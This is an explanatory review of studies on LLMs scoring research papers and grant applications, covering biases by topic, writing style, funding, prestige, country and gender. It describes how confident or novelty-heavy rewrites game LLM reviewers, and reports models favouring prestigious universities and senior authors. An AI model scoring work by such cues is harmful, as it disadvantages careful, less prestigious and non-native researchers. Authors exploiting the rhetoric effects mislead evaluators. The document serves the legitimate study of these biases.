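Some topics and methods may deserve higher scores under the stated criteria. The REF assesses significance, and research on a dangerous virus may well matter more than a survey of dental students. A randomised trial gives better evidence than interviews about whether a drug works. *Research topic contributes to persistent gap in NIH research grants (2019)* reports that Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, asked whether Hoppe's findings arose because reviewers were biased against the less successful topics or because the methods in those fields "need an upgrade".

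Hoppe and colleagues found some evidence against the second possibility. Funded projects on the topics with the lowest funding rates typically produced more influential papers than those on the topics with the highest rates, according to a citation measure that adjusts for field. But the NIH funded only a small share of the applications on the low-rate topics, so the projects it chose may have been unusually good.

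Even if one topic really is better on average, this doesn't justify giving a particular paper a higher score for being about it. A scorer that can't judge a paper precisely will make smaller errors on average if it moves each score towards the average for the topic:

predicted score = w × (score suggested by the paper itself) + (1 − w) × (topic average)

The weight w on the paper's contents is between 0 and 1, and it should be higher when the scorer can learn more from them. Suppose two topics have average scores of 3.2 and 2.8, both fully deserved, and w is 0.5. Two papers whose contents both suggest a score of 3.6 will get 3.4 and 3.2. This may be the most accurate prediction available, but the second paper scores 0.2 points lower than the first because of other people's work. A specialist who reads both papers carefully can rely much less on the topic. The REF's guidance commits its panels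 to assess all types of research in a discipline on a fair and equal basis.

Merit also can't explain the cases where two models disagree about which topics are better. A funder that wants more research on viruses can openly set money aside for the topic instead of adding a hidden bonus to its scores. Applicants can then see the preference and argue against it.

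## Writing style: confident, complex and "novel" wording

Of the words Thelwall tested in health and life sciences articles, "we" had the strongest link to a high score. It appeared in the titles or abstracts of 55.5% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored in the upper half and 39.1% of those in the lower half. The gap was about as large for Gemma 3 27B. LLM scorers may therefore also use style as a proxy for quality. Researchers can test the effect of style, unlike that of topic, with counterfactual rewrites, which confirm some of the biases that the correlations suggest but not others.

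### First-person wording and structured abstracts

The word "here", as in "here we show", had the second-strongest link to high scores. About three-quarters of the articles that used it scored in the upper half with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with only about a quarter of those that used "objectives". Articles with the words "materials", "methods" or "conclusions" also tended to score low. These words are typical headings in structured abstracts, which many medical journals require. Articles with "was" or "were" tended to score low too, probably because these words are common in impersonal sentences such as "blood samples were taken".

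Journals' house styles explain only part of this pattern. "We" was associated with high scores from GPT-OSS-120B within 11 of the 15 journals, and "here" within eight. The evidence on headings is weaker, since "conclusions" was associated with low scores within five journals and "methods" within three. Even within a journal, laboratory scientists may write "we" more often than doctors who report on patients, so the wording may partly reflect the topic.

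If the wording of an abstract affected the scores directly, its influence should shrink when the model also has the full text. That happened with Gemma, where "we" appeared in 50.8% of the articles it scored relatively higher from the abstract and 44.6% of those it scored relatively higher from the full text. With GPT-OSS-120B, the pattern was reversed for "here", which appeared in 7.9% of the first group and 9.7% of the second. Thelwall didn't rewrite any abstracts, so it's unclear whether changing "samples were taken" to "we took samples" would raise a score.

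Thelwall and colleagues found that REF experts' scores have the same link with first-person wording, so the LLMs may have learned it from people.

### Long words and long sentences

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* measures how hard an abstract is to read with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is roughly the American school grade a reader needs to understand the text. An abstract with 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores 17.8, which is well into university. The formula does not measure meaning, and a long technical term raises the grade even if every specialist knows it.

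Abstracts that were harder to read had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 REF fields. They had significantly higher expert scores in only nine fields, and significantly lower ones in six, including education, politics and several humanities subjects. In engineering, the abstracts' reading grade level had a correlation of 0.215 with ChatGPT scores and 0.073 with expert scores.

The expert figures for all 34 fields rely on departmental averages, so Thelwall's own scores for 500 articles per field are a more useful comparison. In clinical medicine, words per sentence correlated at 0.306 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.150 with Thelwall's, while letters per word correlated at 0.234 with ChatGPT's and 0.023 with Thelwall's. Noise in Thelwall's scores could explain the first gap, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference because it would have shrunk both correlations by about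 the same proportion. However, 500 articles are too few to measure those proportions precisely.

ChatGPT's scores rose with abstract length in 22 fields, including history (0.218), but fell in seven, including clinical medicine (−0.311). The study suggests that medical journals' structured abstracts and strict word limits may explain the negative results. The experts' scores rose with length in only three fields and fell in 12.

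Topic could also explain much of the link between complex language and higher scores. Molecular biology uses many long words, such as "phosphorylation", and LLM scorers tend to score research on molecules higher than research on patients. An abstract about gene expression could therefore have both longer words and a higher score, even if word length had no effect on the score.

An experiment supports this explanation. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. One set of rewrites used more sophisticated vocabulary and sentence structure, and another used simpler language. Five LLM reviewers rated the papers from 1 to 10. On average, the complex versions scored 0.02 points higher than the originals and the simple versions 0.01.

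Machine learning papers may differ from medical abstracts, and these reviewers were given the whole paper. But one of the reviewers was GPT-5 mini, which also contributed to the ChatGPT scores in the correlational study. Complex wording alone probably explains little of the correlation, and an author who replaced short words with long ones probably wouldn't get a higher score.

### Claims of novelty

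Authors can describe almost any study as new, and a model that has only the abstract can't check whether it is. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked for such descriptions in 99,245 articles from REF 2021. From 30,303 common three-word phrases, Gemma 3 12B picked out 810 that might signal a novelty claim. Kousha and Thelwall each judged these separately and kept the 282 that both considered clear, such as "the first attempt" and "study provides new".

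About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of the novelty phrases. Their ChatGPT scores averaged 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher than those of other abstracts on all four main panels. The difference was mostly in originality. In medicine and the life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 higher for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. Originality showed the largest difference in 30 of the 34 fields. The other four were arts and humanities fields with few such abstracts.

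This result is consistent with ChatGPT applying each claim to the criterion it concerns. Researchers who write "first study to" are claiming originality, but the phrase gives no information about how carefully they worked. If novelty phrases simply made a good general impression, the scores for rigour should have risen too.

Accurate claims would produce the same pattern, though. Researchers who really have the first evidence of something have more reason to say so, and a good assessor would give them credit for originality. Abstracts with "report the first" averaged 3.58 for originality, 0.35 more than abstracts with other novelty phrases, while those with "the first time" averaged only 0.11 more. Both phrases contain the word "first", so the difference suggests that ChatGPT was also responding to something else in the abstracts, perhaps the findings.

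Kousha and Thelwall also compared ChatGPT's rankings with departments' REF averages. Articles with novelty phrases ranked relatively higher with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 fields. This doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT gives the phrases more credit than experts do, because a perfect scorer could produce the same result. Suppose that a fifth of the articles in every department are more original than the rest, and that only those articles use novelty phrases. A perfect scorer would rank them above the others, but their departmental averages would be no higher, because every department has the same share of them. They would therefore seem to gain from machine scoring even if every score were correct.

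The experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same paper. More assertive claims of novelty raised the average rating by 0.19 points, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. The assertive versions received ratings of 6 or higher, which meant that a paper was acceptable, 12 percentage points more often than the cautious ones. Soundness ratings also changed more than presentation ratings, although the research was the same.

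Other changes of emphasis had similar effects. Highlighting the comparisons in the results raised ratings by 0.29 points, and playing them down lowered ratings by 0.30. Describing the scope of the findings more broadly raised ratings by 0.14, and limiting it to the settings the authors had tested lowered them by 0.29. A reviewer could reasonably defend the effect of highlighting comparisons, since it makes the evidence easier to find, but a lower rating for authors who claim only what they tested is much harder to defend.

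These figures are for whole rewrites rather than particular phrases, since the two LLMs could change captions, tables and emphasis throughout a paper. Ratings generally differed more between the opposing versions by Opus 4.8 than between those by GPT-5.5.

### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested confidence more directly in *Style over Substance?*, using confident and cautious rewrites of 504 papers. They drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of ICLR 2026's 21 subject areas, and removed the authors' details, the figures and the appendices. The rewrites were supposed to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term, and stay roughly the same length.

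The original papers had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters, and the cautious versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. In a 6,000-word paper, that is about 9 hedges in the original, 5 in the confident version and 82 in the cautious one.

Six LLMs gave each version an overall rating from 1 to 10. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and anyone can download the other three. The table shows how often each version scored higher. It also shows how often an LLM rated only one of the two versions above 4.5, the threshold for acceptance.

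| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Ratio | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
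| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often, and none of the six results is likely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's acceptance rate was 18 percentage points higher for the confident versions. Gemma and Qwen rated nearly every paper well above the threshold, so the wording almost never changed their decisions, though it often changed their scores.

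All six reviewers gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, while only three gave them significantly higher marks for clarity. The overall preference for the confident versions held for both accepted and rejected papers, although Gemini's was not significant for the rejected ones. Shortening the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 made little difference.

Of the three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed most closely with human reviewers. Its scores for the original papers were closer to the human average than a typical individual reviewer's. A conference choosing among the three by agreement with human reviewers would therefore have picked the one whose scores depended most consistently on confident wording.

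### How much of this is noise

Some of the changed decisions in the table are due to chance, because each model's scores for the same text varied between runs. The standard deviation was 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The rewrites in native and non-native English give an idea of how many of Gemini's decisions changed by chance. Gemini accepted only the native-sounding version of 11.1% of papers and only the other version of 10.9%, and chance would produce a nearly even split like this. In the confidence test, it accepted only the confident version of 15.1% and only the other version of 10.1%. Most of these changed decisions were therefore probably luck, and confident wording may account for the difference of 5 percentage points.

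For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average gap between the confident and cautious versions was 0.41 points, slightly less than the standard deviation of 0.49 between runs. In a single review, random variation therefore matters about as much as style. Averaging 30 reviews would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.09 but leave the gap unchanged.

### Hedges cost more than boosters gain

Confident wording mostly didn't score better than ordinary wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had the six LLMs review the unaltered papers. All six gave the cautious versions lower scores than the originals, but only two gave the confident versions significantly higher scores. Those gains were small, from 3.55 to 3.62 with GPT-5.5 and from 7.12 to 7.24 with Gemma.

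Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored the originals higher than the confident versions. Gemini's average fell from 5.29 to 4.74, more than twice the gap between its scores for the confident and cautious versions. Rewriting therefore seems to have lowered some scores regardless of style. One possible reason is that Opus 5 was told to remove mentions of appendices, which could make a paper look less thorough. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, about 0.2 points on average across their 12 kinds of rewrite.

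To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a program to add or remove them, then repeated the reviews with the three commercial models.

- **Adding hedges to the confident versions** lowered the scores with all three. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39% of papers scored lower and 6% scored higher.
- **Removing the added boosters from the confident versions** made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 23% scored lower and 14% scored higher.
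- **Adding boosters to the cautious versions** lowered the scores with all three.

The last result is surprising if confident words help. It might be because a text that contains both "clearly" and "may" can seem inconsistent. The program also inserted words by fixed rules, which probably made some sentences awkward. That could help explain this result, as well as part of the penalty for the inserted hedges. Awkwardness is less likely to explain the main result, because Opus 5 wrote both of those versions as ordinary academic prose.

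The original papers contained so few hedges that most of these authors had little to gain by removing them. Authors who hedge much more than others in their field are most at risk. If the penalty is proportional to the number of hedges, three more per 1,000 words would lower a paper's score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 0.1 points. The experiment didn't test such small differences, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

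### Does heavy hedging change the claim?

One defence of the LLM reviewers is that the cautious versions claimed less than the originals, which would fit their lower factual consistency with them. On an automatic consistency test with a maximum score of 1, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident versions scored 0.965. Removing hedges and boosters raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935, so those words accounted for more than half of the gap and other changes accounted for the rest.

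The study's examples show how this can happen. They include rewrites of the paper's own passage on what a rewrite must do and how the team checks it. The confident version changes "should preserve" the scientific content to "preserves", which turns a requirement into a statement of fact. The cautious version changes "we therefore evaluate" to "we therefore attempt to assess", and a reviewer might reasonably think less of a team that only attempted its checks.

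Changes like these probably don't explain the whole effect. About 72% of the sentences in the cautious versions were unchanged from the originals, and the instructions kept the numbers and results the same. The reviewers could see the methods and results, so they could judge the evidence without relying on how sure the authors sounded. A test that used a more natural number of hedges, and had specialists check whether each claim had changed, would better show how much of the effect comes from style alone.

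Hedges can also be informative. Authors who know their data have a weakness are more likely to write "may", so a scorer could reasonably treat the word as a warning, especially if it has only the abstract. But careful authors also hedge because their standards are high. Giving them lower marks for soundness when they hedge discourages the caution that rigorous work requires and favours authors who claim more than they have shown.

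Scoring from abstracts could make this worse, because a paper's caveats may appear only in the full text. Kousha and Thelwall cite an analysis of eight journals from the publisher MDPI, which found that authors in the science journals generally expressed their claims more confidently in the abstract than in the discussion.

### Native and non-native English

The native-sounding versions in *Style over Substance?* used a slightly wider vocabulary and more varied phrases and sentences than the non-native ones. Five of the six reviewers gave the higher score to the native-sounding version slightly more often than to the non-native one, but the ratios ranged only from 0.9 to 1.3 and none was significant. Four reviewers gave the native-sounding versions higher marks for clarity but almost the same marks for soundness, significance and evidence, which is how a fair reviewer should treat slightly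 less polished language.

Confidence raised scores more than native-sounding English did when the two conflicted. For 126 papers, Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared a confident version in non-native English with a cautious version in native English. All six reviewers scored the confident non-native version higher more often than lower, and the difference was significant for four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it higher for 24% of papers and lower for 4%.

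Authors who write in a second language may still be at a disadvantage. Both versions were grammatical and of publishable quality, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the mistakes that many real manuscripts contain. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also cite research showing that native and non-native writers differ in how they express certainty. A penalty for hedging could therefore affect the two groups differently even if vocabulary has no effect.

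### Do human reviewers respond in the same way?

Human reviewers may have similar biases, but the evidence is thin. In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) prepared two versions of each of four abstracts about communication disorders and related subjects. Both versions had the same scientific content, but one followed the usual standards of academic English and the other contained errors such as "in bilingual child" instead of "in bilingual children". Researchers in the field then rated the abstracts' scientific quality as if they were reviewing for a conference.

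Ratings tended to be lower for the versions with errors, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. The difference also can't be compared directly with the LLM results, because Politzer-Ahles and colleagues introduced grammatical errors, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues deliberately avoided.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite two other studies of human reviewers. Sayegh and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated peer review and found a modest association between writing style and recommendations to publish. Saposnik and colleagues (2014) found that submissions to the medical journal *Stroke* from countries where English is not the main language still had lower priority scores and acceptance rates after allowing for other differences. That study was observational, so unmeasured differences in the research or its funding could explain the gap.

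None of this shows whether LLMs are more sensitive to confident wording than people are, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared the LLMs with human reviewers only on the original papers. To test this, they would need to give human reviewers the confident and cautious versions too, and it would not be surprising if people also scored the cautious ones lower.

Even if people are just as sensitive, Thelwall expects that replacing a range of experts with one LLM would increase the overall bias, because the experts' biases presumably differ.

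## Funding mentions, prestige and identity: who gains and who loses

A scorer may also respond to signs of the authors' standing, such as a well-known university, a famous journal or a large grant. The Wolverhampton team gave its trained models journal names and authors' track records, and a full paper usually shows its authors' names, universities and funders. A scorer that sees only a title and abstract may still pick up signs of standing indirectly, if researchers at leading universities choose different topics or write differently.

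### Funding

Experts give funded research higher scores in almost every field. In *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) matched 113,877 REF 2021 articles with funding records from Scopus. Large teams tend to win more funding and get higher scores, so the regressions controlled for the number of authors. External funding was associated with higher odds of a high score in 33 of the 34 fields. The association was strong in medicine, science and engineering, and marginal in some of the social sciences and humanities.

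The regressions estimate odds ratios. As an invented example, suppose the odds ratio is 1.5 and a third of unfunded articles get 4\*. The odds of 4\* are then 0.5 for unfunded articles and 0.75 for funded ones, so 43% of funded articles get 4\*.

The real gap between funded and unfunded articles is probably larger than the regression estimates, because Scopus misses many funders. When Thelwall and colleagues checked samples by hand, almost all the clinical medicine and physics articles that Scopus listed as unfunded had outside funding. Counting funded articles as unfunded makes the two groups look more alike.

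Funders may pick better researchers, and their money may pay for a larger survey or newer equipment. In both cases, funding would be a proxy for real quality. But Thelwall and colleagues also suggest that assessors may see a grant as an achievement in itself and be suspicious of unfunded work in fields where most people have grants. A model trained on the panels' scores would reproduce that preference. The REF data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

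There is very little evidence on how learned scorers treat funding statements. No published experiment seems to have added or removed one and rescored the paper, although this would be one of the easiest counterfactual rewrites to make. The closest evidence is that the word "funding" was associated with high REF scores in medicine and the life sciences, partly because of the *Lancet* journals' house style. Most tests of LLM scorers use only titles and abstracts, where funding rarely appears, so any direct effect would mainly concern scorers that read full papers.

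### Journals, citations and countries

ChatGPT gives higher scores to articles from highly cited journals even when it isn't given the journal's name. In the published version of their regression study, Thelwall and Kurt included each journal's average citation rate as a predictor alongside year, abstract length and country. The journal's citation rate was significantly associated with ChatGPT's scores in all 26 fields. In a separate regression, so was the article's own citation rate.

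According to *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, earlier tests showed that ChatGPT can rarely identify an article's journal or department from the title and abstract, so it probably doesn't look up the journal. Highly cited journals may publish better research, or they may favour topics and styles that ChatGPT scores highly.

Some journals may get low scores because they serve local readers. In veterinary science, medicine and agriculture, journals from countries where English is not the main language were overrepresented among those with the lowest scores. One was a German journal for practising vets, which published a summary of dental disease in pet rabbits. Such an article can be very useful to vets and still deserve a low score for originality under the REF criteria.

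Scores also varied with the first author's country. Thelwall and Kurt compared the ten countries that publish the most with all the others. Articles from Canada scored higher in all 26 fields, significantly in 21, and articles from most of the other nine also tended to score higher. India was the main exception, which Thelwall and Kurt connect with its low spending on research. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage over France, Germany and Italy, and British authors didn't score highest even though the criteria were British.

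Differences between journals explain some of the country gaps. Once the regression included the journal's citation rate, the number of fields with a significant result fell from 18 to 11 for China and from 11 to 5 for Spain, but stayed at 24 for the United States. Wording may explain a little more. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that native-sounding English had a small effect, which varied between models.

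Citation rates vary by country in broadly the same way as ChatGPT scores, though they favour Italy more and count against Japan. Replacing citations with ChatGPT scores might therefore change international comparisons less than expected. But the regression includes no measure of quality, so it can't show whether these countries produce better research or whether both indicators favour them unfairly.

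### University, seniority and publication record

Researchers can test the effect of an author's standing directly by changing the name and university on a paper while leaving the research untouched. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Justice in Judgment* with 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine older LLMs, including GPT-4o mini, rated each paper from 1 to 10. Each time, the paper listed one invented author at one of 16 real institutions. Eight were highly ranked, such as MIT and Tsinghua University, and eight ranked much lower, such as the universities of Lagos and Rostock.

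One further test varied the author's career stage (senior researcher or undergraduate), and another varied the author's publication record (100 papers in leading venues or none). The table shows how often each version of the same paper got the higher rating, averaged over accepted and rejected papers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Strong university / weak university | Senior researcher / undergraduate | 100 publications / none |
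|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15% / 7% | 22% / 4% | 41% / under 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26% / 8% | 44% / 4% | 29% / 8% |
| QwQ 32B | 22% / 10% | 29% / 7% | 44% / 3% |
| Mistral Small | 14% / 5% | 33% / 1% | 37% / 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% / 1% | 6% / under 1% | 19% / under 1% |
| Ministral 8B | 5% / 2% | 14% / under 1% | 9% / 2% |

All nine models favoured strong universities, but career stage and publication record usually had larger effects. Assuming every difference in rating was one point, a long publication record raised GPT-4o mini's average rating by about 0.4 points, and a strong university raised it by about 0.09. The 0.4-point effect is about as large as the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings for confident and cautious wording.

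Some of the reviews mention the university openly. One by QwQ 32B describes an MIT affiliation as "a good sign", and one by Gemini contains the comment that Savannah State University "raises a flag for potential lack of resources and expertise".

The university also changed some acceptance decisions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a threshold for each model based on its ratings without any author details. Gemini moved 16.7% of the rejected papers above the threshold with a strong university and 10.3% with a weak one, so only about 6 percentage points reflect prestige. For QwQ 32B the figures were 21.4% and 17.5%, a difference of 4 points.

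Prestige overlaps with country in this experiment. Four of the eight weak universities were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and their invented authors had names typical of those countries. But country can't explain the whole result. Savannah State is in the United States, and its invented authors had the same names as those at MIT. Its papers still beat those from strong universities in only 6.2% of Gemini's comparisons, about the same as the 5.9% for the University of Gondar in Ethiopia.

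### Biases that whole numbers hide

Whole-number ratings can hide a small bias, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a "soft" rating from the model's probabilities, as Thelwall and Yang did for REF scores. Ministral 8B gave accepted papers from strong universities a higher whole-number rating in 4.3% of comparisons, but a higher soft rating in 68.6%. For weak universities, the figures were 1.5% and 26.6%.

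Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that developers' later training of these models may have hidden the bias without removing it. Rounding could produce the same pattern, because if a strong university affiliation raises the soft rating from 6.10 to 6.15, the most likely whole number will usually stay at 6. The 68.6% also includes differences as small as 0.01, so the preference was consistent but may not have been large.

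Averaging many runs, as users of LLM scorers often do, would tend to bring out the same hidden preference.

### The same state, but a different university

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, separated prestige from country by using only American universities. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, also in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, with 40 invented names, and produced 402,500 responses.

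Papers attributed to less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences. The editor results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller, and most were not significant after the correction. Simply showing the reviewer an author's identity reduced rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.

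The large number of responses makes the results precise for these ten papers, but ten papers are a small sample. All had passed peer review at a leading journal, so the results may not apply to weaker submissions. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

Human reviewers respond to prestige too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, where hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. An LLM that prefers these institutions may have learned the preference from people.

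A model can sometimes identify a paper's authors even when their names are removed. Before the experiment, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, although the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. Howell and colleagues think the titles and names were already in its training data through preprints and media coverage. They had to change the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone. Most papers get much less publicity, so this problem may mainly affect well-known researchers.

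*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance papers, suggests that an LLM's judgement can be useful without relying on the authors' standing. Papers that the LLM scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of three leading finance journals within two years. This is an increase of 2.9 percentage points from a base of 6.5%, after allowing for the authors' university, publication record and editorial experience. However, none of these author characteristics predicted publication in this sample, perhaps because a conference committee had already selected the papers. Relying on standing would therefore hardly have helped the LLM's predictions, and the result doesn't show that the LLM would ignore standing elsewhere.

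### Gender

Experiments that change only the author's name have found small and inconsistent gender effects. In *Justice in Judgment*, Mistral Small rated papers attributed to the University of Gondar higher under a woman's name in about 10% of comparisons and higher under a man's name in 5%. For rejected papers attributed to the same university, Gemini rated the version with a man's name higher in 19% of comparisons and the version with a woman's name higher in 13%.

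Gender may matter more in combination with prestige. Howell and colleagues found that attributing a paper to a less prestigious university hurt women more than men, in both the reviewer's quality scores and its recommendations to reject.

Kousha and Thelwall cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who changed the author information on 330 economics papers. Three LLMs rated papers higher when they were attributed to leading male economists than when they were attributed to leading female economists or had no named author. The men may have been better known than the women, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of gender from that of reputation.

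Men seem to do slightly better from ChatGPT's scores than from the REF's, even when ChatGPT isn't given authors' names. Kousha and Thelwall's study of 89,744 REF 2021 articles found that, in 23 of the 34 fields, articles with male first authors gained more in rank under ChatGPT than those with female first authors. The difference was significant in 13 fields, favouring men in 11 and women in clinical medicine and area studies. Most of the differences were small.

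Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 34 tests, so the pattern is probably real. But it doesn't prove that ChatGPT is biased. The REF scores were departmental averages, so even a perfect scorer could produce this result, as with novelty phrases.

Abstract complexity doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because ChatGPT tends to score complex abstracts higher and women's abstracts were more complex in 20 of the 34 fields. Topic is a more likely explanation. In UK research, women outnumber men by 19 to 1 in maternity and midwifery, and men outnumber women by 12.5 to 1 in geometry and topology. A scorer that favours certain topics or methods within a field could therefore help one gender, even if it isn't given names.

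### Universities in the REF experiment

In the REF experiment, Thelwall and colleagues calculated how each university's funding would change if a model scored half of the older articles in the eight most predictable fields. For small submissions, funding for the model-scored articles changed by up to 25%, but the overall change would have been up to 8% because experts would still have scored 68.7% of the articles. For universities with more than 250 articles, the largest changes were 6% for the model-scored articles and 2% overall.

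Small submissions suffer most because they have fewer articles over which errors can cancel out. Suppose an article earns 0.5 funding units on average, and the error for each article has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the errors are independent, the typical error in a university's average is

0.4 / √n

where n is the number of articles. That is 0.09 units for 20 articles, or 18% of the university's money. For 500 articles it is 0.018 units, or 3.6%.

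Correlations between universities' actual and predicted totals don't show these losses and gains. The correlations ranged from 0.945 to 0.998 in the REF experiment, and the correlation is even higher in the invented example below.

| University | Actual funding units | Predicted funding units | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12.5 | +25% |
| B | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| C | 100 | 104 | +4% |
| D | 200 | 194 | −3% |
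| E | 400 | 408 | +2% |

The correlation here is 0.9995, even though A's funding rises by a quarter and B's falls by a fifth. As in the REF experiment, the correlation is this high mainly because the universities differ in size.

The prediction errors also moderately favoured smaller universities, smaller submissions and submissions with lower scores. A likely reason is that a model with limited information makes departments look more alike than they are. If it misclassifies 20% of 4\* articles as 3\* and 20% of 3\* articles as 4\*, a department with 60 articles at 4\* and 40 at 3\* would appear to have 56 at 4\*, a loss of four. A department with 20 at 4\* and 80 at 3\* would appear to have 32 at 4\*, a gain of 12. If small submissions tend to get lower scores, the same effect would help them.

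The active learning method, in which experts scored the least predictable articles, reduced this bias but didn't remove it. A university's overall score could still change by up to 14%, though by no more than 2.6% for larger submissions.

Thelwall and colleagues found no overall advantage or disadvantage for women, early-career researchers or interdisciplinary work. The result for early-career researchers is somewhat surprising, since the models' inputs included authors' track records. Some fields did show differences, such as an advantage for interdisciplinary research in economics, but the labels for interdisciplinary work were unreliable. These comparisons also can't reveal any bias that the models inherited from the panels.

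### Could an early advantage become permanent?

Machine scores can affect the data that developers use to train later scorers. Suppose two groups of researchers do equally good work, but a model gives group A an extra 0.1 points. If the next model learns partly from those scores, it will learn some of the old bias and may add its own. If p is the share of training scores that came from the previous model, b is the new bias each time, and the remaining scores come from unbiased experts, the gap grows as

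gapₙ₊₁ = b + p × gapₙ

With b = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.15, then 0.175, and levels off at 0.2. With p = 0.9, it keeps growing towards a full point. Fresh expert scores limit the growth if the experts don't share the bias. If a new model adds no bias (b = 0), the gap shrinks each round.

Money could also produce feedback. A researcher who wins a grant because of a biased score can hire staff, buy equipment and publish more. The next score may then be higher because of the grant, the longer publication record or a move to a better-known university. Some of this later advantage would be real, because the money may have improved the research, so even a correct second score could preserve the effect of the earlier bias.

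Evidence supports several parts of this argument. Older LLMs give higher ratings to authors with long publication records and prestigious affiliations. Grants are also associated with later success. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of Danish research council grants in which recipients were twice as likely as rejected applicants to become full professors, though the council may have picked people who would have succeeded anyway. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were written with help from an LLM, and developers could train future models on such reviews.

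No published study seems to have followed a scorer through several rounds in which its scores influenced both the funding and the next set of training data, so the complete loop is still an inference. *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models* (Thelwall, 2025) also discusses system-wide effects, such as changes in how researchers behave, but it is an opinion paper.

The risk also depends on how institutions use the scores. If experts score a new sample for each REF without seeing any predictions, the training data stay independent of earlier models. Most focus group members preferred an option that would have let panels see the predictions while they settled difficult cases. Some of the experts' scores might then follow the machine's, and the next model would be trained on them as if they were independent judgements.

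## Scoring grant applications: the evidence and the first uses by funders

Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Funders therefore have good reason to want machine scoring, but most of the evidence for it comes from tests on published papers. The few tests on grant applications have mostly found weak to moderate agreement with experts, but some funders already use machines to screen applications.

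### Why proposals are harder to score than papers

A proposal has no results yet, so a grant score is partly a forecast. Even later results may not show whether a score was right. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* gives the example of a vaccine idea that researchers abandon because of unexpected side effects, even though the proposal may still have been good.

Applicants also write proposals to persuade. Researchers promote their work in papers too, but a reader can check a paper's claims against its results. LLM scorers respond to confident wording even when they have the results, and they may respond more strongly when there are no results.

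Researchers have had few proposals to study, because funders usually keep unsuccessful applications and reviewers' scores confidential. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality* (2026), Sandström and Thelwall used 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, made public through a freedom of information request. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the reviewers' scores when the model read only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full texts. On average, the models' scores correlated more with each other (0.34) than with the reviewers' scores (0.22). This may be because the models share some preferences, but averaged machine scores also contain less random variation than reviewers' scores, which raises the correlation between models.

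*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested whether LLMs detect changes made to proposals, using only six proposals. The LLMs made some useful suggestions but weren't good enough to replace reviewers.

A trained model also needs past decisions to learn from. A funder can supply its reviewers' scores or a list of funded applications, but neither shows how the research would have turned out. Awards are probably the worse guide to quality, because they also depend on the budget and on which other applications arrived that year.

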